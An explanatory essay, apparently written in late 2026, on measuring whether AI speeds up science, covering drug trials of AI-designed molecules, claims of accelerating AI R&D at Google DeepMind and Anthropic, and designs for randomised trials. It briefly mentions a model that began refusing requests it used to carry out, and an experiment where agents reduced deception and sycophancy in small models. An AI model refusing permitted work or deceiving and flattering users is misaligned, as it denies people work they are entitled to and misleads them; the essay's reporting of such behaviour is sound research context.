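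Establishing the function of CRISPR took 20 years. Researchers noticed the repeats in 1987, and experiments showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses. The gene-editing method followed in 2012. Research methods have improved greatly since then, so establishing ART's function may take far less time. But in 21.5 hours the agents did only the part of the work that CRISPR researchers had finished in 1987.

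## Do the gains reach medicines and better AI systems?

It can take years to settle whether a powder or an enzyme system is new, but it is easier to agree on whether computer chips have improved or a drug helps patients. Some economists therefore measure the final outcome instead of counting discoveries. They divide the outcome's rate of improvement by the research effort behind it and call the result research productivity.

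### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied this method to Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of roughly 41% a year. If 100 researchers achieved this in the early 1970s, each accounted for 0.41 percentage points. The same growth later took more than 18 times as many researchers. With 1,800 researchers, each would account for only about 0.023 points.

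The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that chip researchers' productivity falls by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. A tool that doubled every chip researcher's productivity once would make up for about a decade of decline. To keep Moore's law going with a fixed number of researchers, tools would have to raise productivity by about 7% every year.

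The blog Nintil points out that this approach measures how much a given amount of progress cost, not whether progress has slowed.

The method also doesn't require judging whether an idea is new. If an engineer makes a transistor smaller with a trick from a forgotten 1970s paper, the improvement counts as much as one from a new idea. Worthless papers add nothing to the outcome, however many new phrases they contain. But research productivity can't separate the effects of finding existing knowledge and creating new knowledge.

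AI makes research effort harder to define. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Suppose a company spends $100 million on scientists, adds $100 million of AI computing, and then improves its product twice as fast. By this measure, its research productivity hasn't changed, because its effort has doubled too. Judging whether AI speeds up discovery therefore requires looking at the pace of improvement as well as its cost.

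The method also can't identify a cause by itself. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for new drugs approved in the United States fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was down fivefold from 1970. If a popular AI tool had gone on sale in 2007, people might well have credited it with the recovery.

### From laboratory to approval

Medicines are also a slow way to test whether AI speeds up discovery. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates how long each stage of drug development takes and how many candidates pass it. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials test whether it works in much larger groups.

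| Stage | Typical years | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory tests | 5.5 | |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% |

The whole process takes 13.5 years. Multiplying the pass rates shows that about 12% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients.

AI companies have reported their largest time savings in the years before the trials. Insilico Medicine uses AI to choose a drug's target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug acts on) and to design the drug molecule. It says its drug rentosertib took about 18 months to get from a target to a final molecule, and under 30 months in total to reach the first test in people. That is about three years less than the typical 5.5 years. If the trials take as long as before, total development time falls from 13.5 years to 10.5.

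Patients would then get each drug three years earlier, which matters a great deal to them, but more drugs wouldn't necessarily arrive each year. If a company still puts ten molecules into trials every year and the same share fail, it gets the same number of approvals a year. For a lasting rise, more candidates must enter trials or a smaller share must fail.

### Why phase 1 is the easy part

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports trial results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded (87.5%), far above the historical average. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, close to the usual rate of 34%. At that usual rate, ten drugs would produce at least four successes about 46% of the time.

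If the phase 1 rate held and the later rates stayed at their historical averages, about 19% of candidates would reach patients instead of 12%. The 19% estimate may be too optimistic, because some of the extra molecules that pass phase 1 may fail in phase 2.

The difference between the phases makes sense. A molecule can fail phase 1 because it is toxic or because the body breaks it down too fast, and software trained on thousands of earlier molecules can help chemists avoid both problems. Phase 2 mostly tests whether the target matters in the disease. Many AI-discovered drugs act on targets that other companies had tried in people, so researchers already knew that blocking the target was reasonably safe. A high success rate in phase 1 may therefore reflect good chemistry and cautious choices of target, with little new biology.

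Chemists designed the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, for example, with software from Schrödinger that combines physics calculations with machine learning. Its owner, Takeda, reported successful phase 3 trials in December 2025. The drug blocks an enzyme called TYK2, but American regulators had approved another TYK2 blocker for psoriasis in 2022, so researchers already knew that blocking the enzyme could treat the disease. Zasocitinib may well be better for patients, but biologists learn little about psoriasis from it.

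### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, which blocks the enzyme TNIK, is a more interesting test because its target was less familiar. Researchers had mostly studied TNIK in cancer, but Insilico's software selected it as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on most doses as on placebo, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The team also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and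 fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

That is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But the groups were very small, and the 95% confidence interval was 11 to 186 millilitres for the high dose and −116 to 76 for placebo. If we treat the groups as independent, the difference of 119 millilitres has an interval of roughly −11 to 248, so it could be due to chance. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

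Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped REC-994 in May 2025 because promising trends in the drug's first trial did not last. REC-994 was meant to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain.

By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a molecule that AI had designed, but AI had helped find a new use for an approved drug. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI searched a database of published biomedical findings for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug. American regulators authorised it for emergency use in some hospital patients that November and fully approved it for Covid-19 in 2022. In the large British trial RECOVERY, 12% of patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those not given it.

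The proposal to use baricitinib combined published findings, as Swanson's idea about fish oil did, but large trials later supported this one. The treatment reached patients within nine months because doctors already knew the drug's safety and dose. Here, better use of existing knowledge led to a medical gain much faster than designing a new molecule could have. The proposal was based partly on the idea that baricitinib might stop the virus from entering cells, but the drug probably helped patients mainly by calming the immune system.

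None of this means that AI has failed in drug discovery. Approval figures for 2026 mostly reflect research from before current AI existed. A molecule that a company began working on in 2024 would reach patients in about 2037 on the usual schedule, or 2034 if AI saved three years. AlphaFold2 had also produced no visible rise in early drug tests by 2024.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Results come sooner in AI research, because a company can train and test a new model within months. If AI helps researchers build better AI, the effect should appear in the models' abilities.

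In October 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that an internal index of the models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon, the new model, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

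The share of code that AI writes is an input, like hours saved or papers published. It is a poor measure of the pace of research if people still decide what to build and then wait for the same experiments to finish. In the 88% figure, a corrected typo also counts as much as a redesigned training method.

Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build their successors, which then help build the next ones. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists the work involved as designing the structure of models, tuning settings, generating training data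 and finding bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs without people.

The two accounts can both be true. If AI research gets harder, as chip research did, AI's help may only keep the pace steady. Suppose harder problems reduce what each researcher achieves by 17% over a year, while AI raises it by 20%. Each researcher then achieves almost exactly as much as before (0.83 × 1.20 ≈ 1). AI has made a major contribution, because progress would have slowed without it, but the index shows no acceleration.

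They also cover different periods. The report came out with Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, so it couldn't cover the later three. A faster release schedule is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release several versions of similar ability close together. Faisal describes the models as offering different trade-offs between speed and depth.

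The two accounts of what drove the gains are in some tension. The company credited computing power and organisation for Argon, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit for the lab's recent progress, apparently including Argon. The safety report deserves more weight on the question of pace because it relied on an index, and coverage of the interview gives no measurement. The statements also had different audiences. A safety report may make a company look cautious, while an interview about a run of new products may make it look as if it is winning.

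### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR, an outside group that had earlier measured AI's effect on software developers, found a different result at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

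The published case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

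METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen only to about 1.18 without AI. AI's share of the acceleration matters more than the total for judging its contribution, but is much less certain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. But other causes, such as better ideas from people, remain possible.

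For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. These models would have sped up progress on those measures even if people had invented them without any help from AI. This is less of a problem for METR's comparison, because the first reasoning models came out in 2024, within its baseline period. A later invention could still have the same effect.

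Readers can't check most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and the stated reason was to protect information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that even the published acceleration is much clearer when the graph includes models Anthropic has not released. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

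This may help explain why the two companies' results differ. They used different indexes, and Google assessed itself while METR is independent, though METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The effect may also exist at Anthropic but not, or not yet, at Google.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company set the threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The middle estimate of 1.9 is just under two, so the published index alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic has passed the threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

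If METR is right, AI has affected outcomes in AI research much more than in medicine. New models can be tested without year-long patient trials, and much of the research takes place on computers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its index covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

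METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. An experiment from August 2026 shows more clearly what AI could already do alone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe AI agents at Anthropic that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents tackled ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

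For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks without making it much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the team had held back, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only found a way to raise particular scores.

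The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem.

That is a real research result, but the agents could choose ideas largely by trying them and checking their benchmark scores. Suppose 28 people contribute one idea each and agents try 100 ideas of the same average quality. The best of the 128 will come from the agents 78% of the time (100/128). Making many quick attempts with a reliable score can therefore produce better results than good judgement. People had also identified the ten failures and built the benchmarks before the agents started.

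### Choosing what to try

A second test from the same month had no such score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave language models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%.

With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct choices, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, luck could explain much of its lead over chance. The right answers are also unclear, since people disagreed with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs. The labels record what experts thought of the proposals, not how the research turned out.

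Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). A model with no skill would score below 50% about half the time, so Astra's judgement isn't necessarily worse than chance. But an earlier Astra model had settled several of Erdős's conjectures two months before, so the score does suggest that skill at solving problems doesn't automatically bring skill at choosing them.

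Poor choices do more harm when ideas are expensive to test. Suppose a laboratory has 20 pairs of ideas, each with one good idea and one bad one, and can test only one from each pair. Choosing at random finds 10 good ideas. A judge who is right 60% of the time finds 12, and one who is right 77% of the time finds about 15. Anthropic's agents could avoid this problem by testing many ideas against a benchmark. A drug company can't do that, because each wrong choice of target may take up years of work before a phase 2 trial reveals the mistake.

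## How could a study separate the two effects?

If AI has improved only access to knowledge, we should see different changes in science than if it also helps create knowledge.

| Measurement | If only access has improved | If AI also helps create knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Time until others use a published result | Shorter | No further change |
| Citations of old work and distant fields | More | No further change |
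| Projects that repeat published work | Fewer | No further change |
| Listed open problems resolved per attempt | Little change | More |
| New findings per team that survive a prior-work search | No more than the saved time explains | More than the saved time explains |
| Hours saved, projects started, papers posted | More | More |

The first three measurements (hours saved, projects started and papers posted) can show that access has improved, but not whether AI does anything more. A modest rise in new findings would also fit both hypotheses. If finding and reading take a quarter of scientists' time, a perfect search tool could raise output by up to a third. Faster search alone could therefore explain a 20% rise in new findings, but a 60% rise would be hard to explain that way.

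A study that counts open problems should also separate new solutions from ones found in the literature. When GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems, the list of open problems got shorter even though nobody had solved anything new.

### A trial with three arms

A randomised trial could measure both effects on the same kind of scientists. A third of the teams would work without AI, a third would use AI only to search for papers and summarise them, and a third could use AI however they liked. After two years, judges would count each team's new results that passed both the field's own test and a search of prior work.

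The results in this example are invented, with 100 teams in each arm:

| Arm | Validated new results per team |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0 |
| AI for search and summary only | 2.4 |
| Full AI | 3.0 |

Better access itself leads to new results, so a trial that compared only full AI with no AI would show a gain of 1.0 but not how much of it came from access. The middle arm lets researchers divide that gain into an access effect of 0.4 and an added effect of 0.6 from full AI.

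Chance could account for part of either difference. If each team's results arrive independently at a steady average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is then √((2.0 + 2.4)/100) = 0.21 for the access effect, so that effect is 1.9 standard errors. For the added effect of full AI, the standard error is √((2.4 + 3.0)/100) = 0.23, so that effect is 2.6 standard errors.

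Researchers usually require an effect of at least 1.96 standard errors, so the access effect would fall just short of statistical significance. If the true effects were 0.4 and 0.6, a trial of this size would detect the first only about 48% of the time and the second about 73% of the time. Detecting the access effect 80% of the time would take about 216 teams per arm. Real research output is also more uneven than a Poisson distribution, because a few teams produce a large share of the results. If the variance were twice the mean, the trial would need about 430 teams per arm, although adjusting for each team's earlier output would recover some precision.

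The teams could also record their hours. If the teams without AI spent a quarter of their time on finding and reading, saved time alone could raise their output to at most 2.0 × 1.33 = 2.67. The search-only teams' 2.4 is below that limit and the full-AI teams' 3.0 is above it, but with 100 teams per arm, the gap between 3.0 and 2.67 could easily be chance. The search-only teams' output is a better guide to the effect of access than this calculated limit, because their output also reflects benefits of access other than saved time.

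### Trials of scientists so far

No published trial seems to have these three arms, but several have given AI tools to randomly chosen scientists. The most relevant is Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). In March 2026 the company recruited social scientists who didn't yet use coding agents and gave a random 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. Six months after the trial began, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not posted or submitted more papers.

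Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey from the start of the same project, shows why randomisation matters. It compared regular users of coding agents with other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage.

| Outcome over six months | Regular users compared with others | Randomly given access compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | About 10% more | 14% more |
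| Working papers posted | About 75% more | No increase |
| Papers submitted to journals | No clear difference | No increase |

Anthropic warned against concluding from the survey alone that coding agents greatly increase the number of working papers, because early adopters may already have been more productive. The trial suggests that this warning was right, though the two comparisons aren't quite equivalent. Two months of access is short, and people who hadn't yet adopted the tool may have had less to gain from it.

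The trial can't separate access from creation either. Claude Code can write and run an analysis, which is part of establishing a new result, but it can also explain a method that the researcher would otherwise have looked up. An increase in the number of projects started would therefore fit both hypotheses.

Another three-arm trial instead varied how much the AI did on its own. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code and propose further checks. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams that let it lead. Teams without AI also found more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams.

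The events took place in 2024, so the 37% is a poor guide to current agents. The design is still useful because some of the papers contained errors that the organisers had found but not made public, so no team could look them up. But the teams were checking existing results. In a trial of discovery, the organisers would have to judge results that nobody knew beforehand.

The largest trial measured a much smaller step, whether researchers revised their preprints. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024, with AI-written feedback emailed to authors for a random half. Over the next month, the feedback group posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the control group. This was a 12.55% increase, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was concentrated among early-career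 authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. The trial shows that AI feedback can prompt researchers to revise, but it doesn't show that they discovered more.

Wang and colleagues could run such a large trial because arXiv automatically records every revision. Experts have to check each team's discoveries, so trials that count validated discoveries will tend to be small. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026) describes a registered two-year trial with 128 participants, mainly doctoral students and junior female economists. Half will get a general-purpose AI and half a specialised suite that gives detailed feedback on papers. Both groups will have AI, so the trial will compare two tools rather than measure the effect of having AI.

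Their plan requires 64 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations between people, and 393 per arm to detect an effect of 0.2. The access effect in the invented example is about 0.27 standard deviations, so a trial with 64 teams per arm would detect it only about a third of the time.

### Switching off an agent's search

This kind of comparison is much easier to run on AI agents, because the same agent can attempt the same problems with and without a search tool. *PACE* (2026) describes an agent that researches and proves mathematical statements, and reports the agent's results under three conditions.

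| What the agent could search | Complete proofs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.3% |
| Abstracts from before a cut-off date | 39.2% |
| The live web | 56.9% |

These percentages fit 18, 20 and 29 solved problems out of 51. Access to older abstracts therefore seems to have added only two solutions, which could be chance. Live web search added nine more, but the web may have contained the published solutions. Comparing no search with live search would not separate finding background knowledge that helps with a proof from finding the proof itself. The condition with a cut-off date is a fairer test of whether background knowledge helps.

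Search can also make the difference between some success and none. *Aria* (2025) tests an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean and normally looks up the formal name of each concept in Lean's library. Without the lookup tool, the agent relied on the language model's memory, which supplied definitions that don't exist. It got none of its hardest problems right. On moderately difficult problems, it partly recovered by using Lean's error messages to correct the names.

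These results suggest that the effects of access and creation may not simply add together. If an agent can't write a usable formal statement without looking things up, better reasoning alone won't help much. The three-arm trial couldn't detect this because it tests AI's other abilities only in combination with search. A fourth arm could give teams AI that analyses data and writes proofs but can't search. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these teams produced 2.2 results each. AI's other abilities would then add 0.2 results without search (2.2 − 2.0) but 0.6 with it (3.0 − 2.4).

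A trial would need about 470 teams per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference of 0.4 between the two effects, which is realistic for AI agents but hardly for people. Even then, switching off search wouldn't completely remove access to existing knowledge, because the model would still have what it learned in training.

### What could go wrong

Keeping the no-AI group away from AI may be the hardest part. METR's developers refused to work without it even for some of their tasks, and scientists in this group would have to do so for two years. In Anthropic's trial, 25% of the control group used AI for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code. If a quarter of the teams in both restricted arms secretly used full AI, the invented access effect would shrink from 0.4 to 0.3 and the added effect of full AI from 0.6 to 0.45. The trial would then need about 420 teams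 per arm instead of 216 to detect the access effect reliably.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, collected remedies from interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. Organisers can issue laptops that block AI sites, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people who broke the rules admit it. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla promise their control group the better tool once the trial ends, which gives people less reason to seek it out early. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. If too few scientists will give up AI, researchers could drop the no-AI arm. They could then no longer measure the access effect, but they could still measure what AI's other abilities add by comparing search-only teams with full-AI teams.

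The search-only arm is hard to limit to search, because a summary can easily include a new inference. When GPT-5 searched for work on Erdős problem 750, it found a partial result in a paper and then deduced something the paper did not mention. A stricter tool could return only passages and short summaries with a source for every sentence. The judges would also have to check a sample of the logs for ideas that came from the AI.

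The tools will change during the trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to carry out, which meant "comparing apples and oranges". Companies could guarantee a fixed version, but a two-year trial would then test a model that most scientists had stopped using. It might be better to upgrade both AI arms on the same day and report the results for each period separately. The comparison between arms would stay fair, although it would measure the effect of a series of models rather than a single one.

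A cheaper alternative is to use the gradual release of a new tool. One interviewee pointed out that companies often can't give a tool to everyone at once. If a company chose the order by lottery, scientists who got the tool later would serve as a control group for those who got it earlier. The comparison would work only while the delay lasted, and a few months is too short for most discoveries.

Scientists will know whether they are using AI, but the people judging their results can be kept from knowing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 153 beginners worked in a physical laboratory with either AI or only the internet, and kept the investigators blind to who had which. In a trial of discovery, the wording of a paper might reveal whether AI was used, so the judges should see each result as a short statement in a standard format, with its proof or data. The search for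 prior work should also be equally thorough for every group. DeepMind's count of new Erdős solutions fell from nine to four as people kept looking for earlier ones, so searching harder for earlier versions of the AI teams' results than of other teams' would make AI look worse than it is.

Important results take time to recognise, and there is no good remedy for this yet. Trials in mathematics can use problems that experts ranked by importance beforehand. In other fields, researchers could commit to counting the important results again after five and ten years, but by then the answer would be about very old AI.

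Funders hope that better early indicators will help. The British government set up the UK Metascience Unit in 2024 to study science itself. The unit has a budget of £49 million for 2026 to 2030, and its main focus until 2028 is science in an age of AI, according to *UK Metascience Unit* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) reports that the unit wants to develop AI-based indicators of novelty, rigour and impact and validate each one before use. The unit would have to repeat the validation as AI changes how people work, since an indicator can stop working, just as polished writing is no longer a reliable sign of quality in preprints.

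The unit is also launching a national survey of AI use in research. UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI’s impact on science* describes a £4 million programme for 29 early-career researchers in Britain, the United States and Canada. These projects should produce much better descriptions of how scientists use AI. But the large randomised trials that the unit describes are about how UKRI awards money, not what scientists discover with different AI tools.

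### The materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to have done most of this already. It described a large American company that had given its more than 1,000 researchers access, in a randomised order, to an AI tool for proposing new materials. The Decoder reported that the paper claimed teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

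The study appeared to avoid most of the weaknesses of other evidence. Giving scientists AI in a random order would mean that the ambitious ones had not simply adopted it first. The outcomes were materials, patents and products instead of papers or estimates of time saved. A 44% rise is above the limit of about a third for saved search time, so it suggested that AI was helping to make new discoveries. The gains were smaller closer to the market, as one would expect if later stages were bottlenecks. Economists discussed the paper widely, and *Nature* covered it.

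In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists thanked in a footnote of the paper, had taken their concerns to the university, which held a confidential review. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was still influencing projections about AI and science. Student privacy law prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review, so the public doesn't know exactly what was wrong. The discredited 44% figure leaves open whether AI has a large effect.

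A randomised design protects against an unfair comparison, but not against data that nobody else can check. The paper did not name the company, so readers could not ask it whether the tool, the lottery or the materials existed. A convincing trial would need a plan published before it started and an independent group with access to the raw records. Outcomes that outsiders can see would also help, such as the revisions in Wang and colleagues' trial, which are all in arXiv's public version histories.
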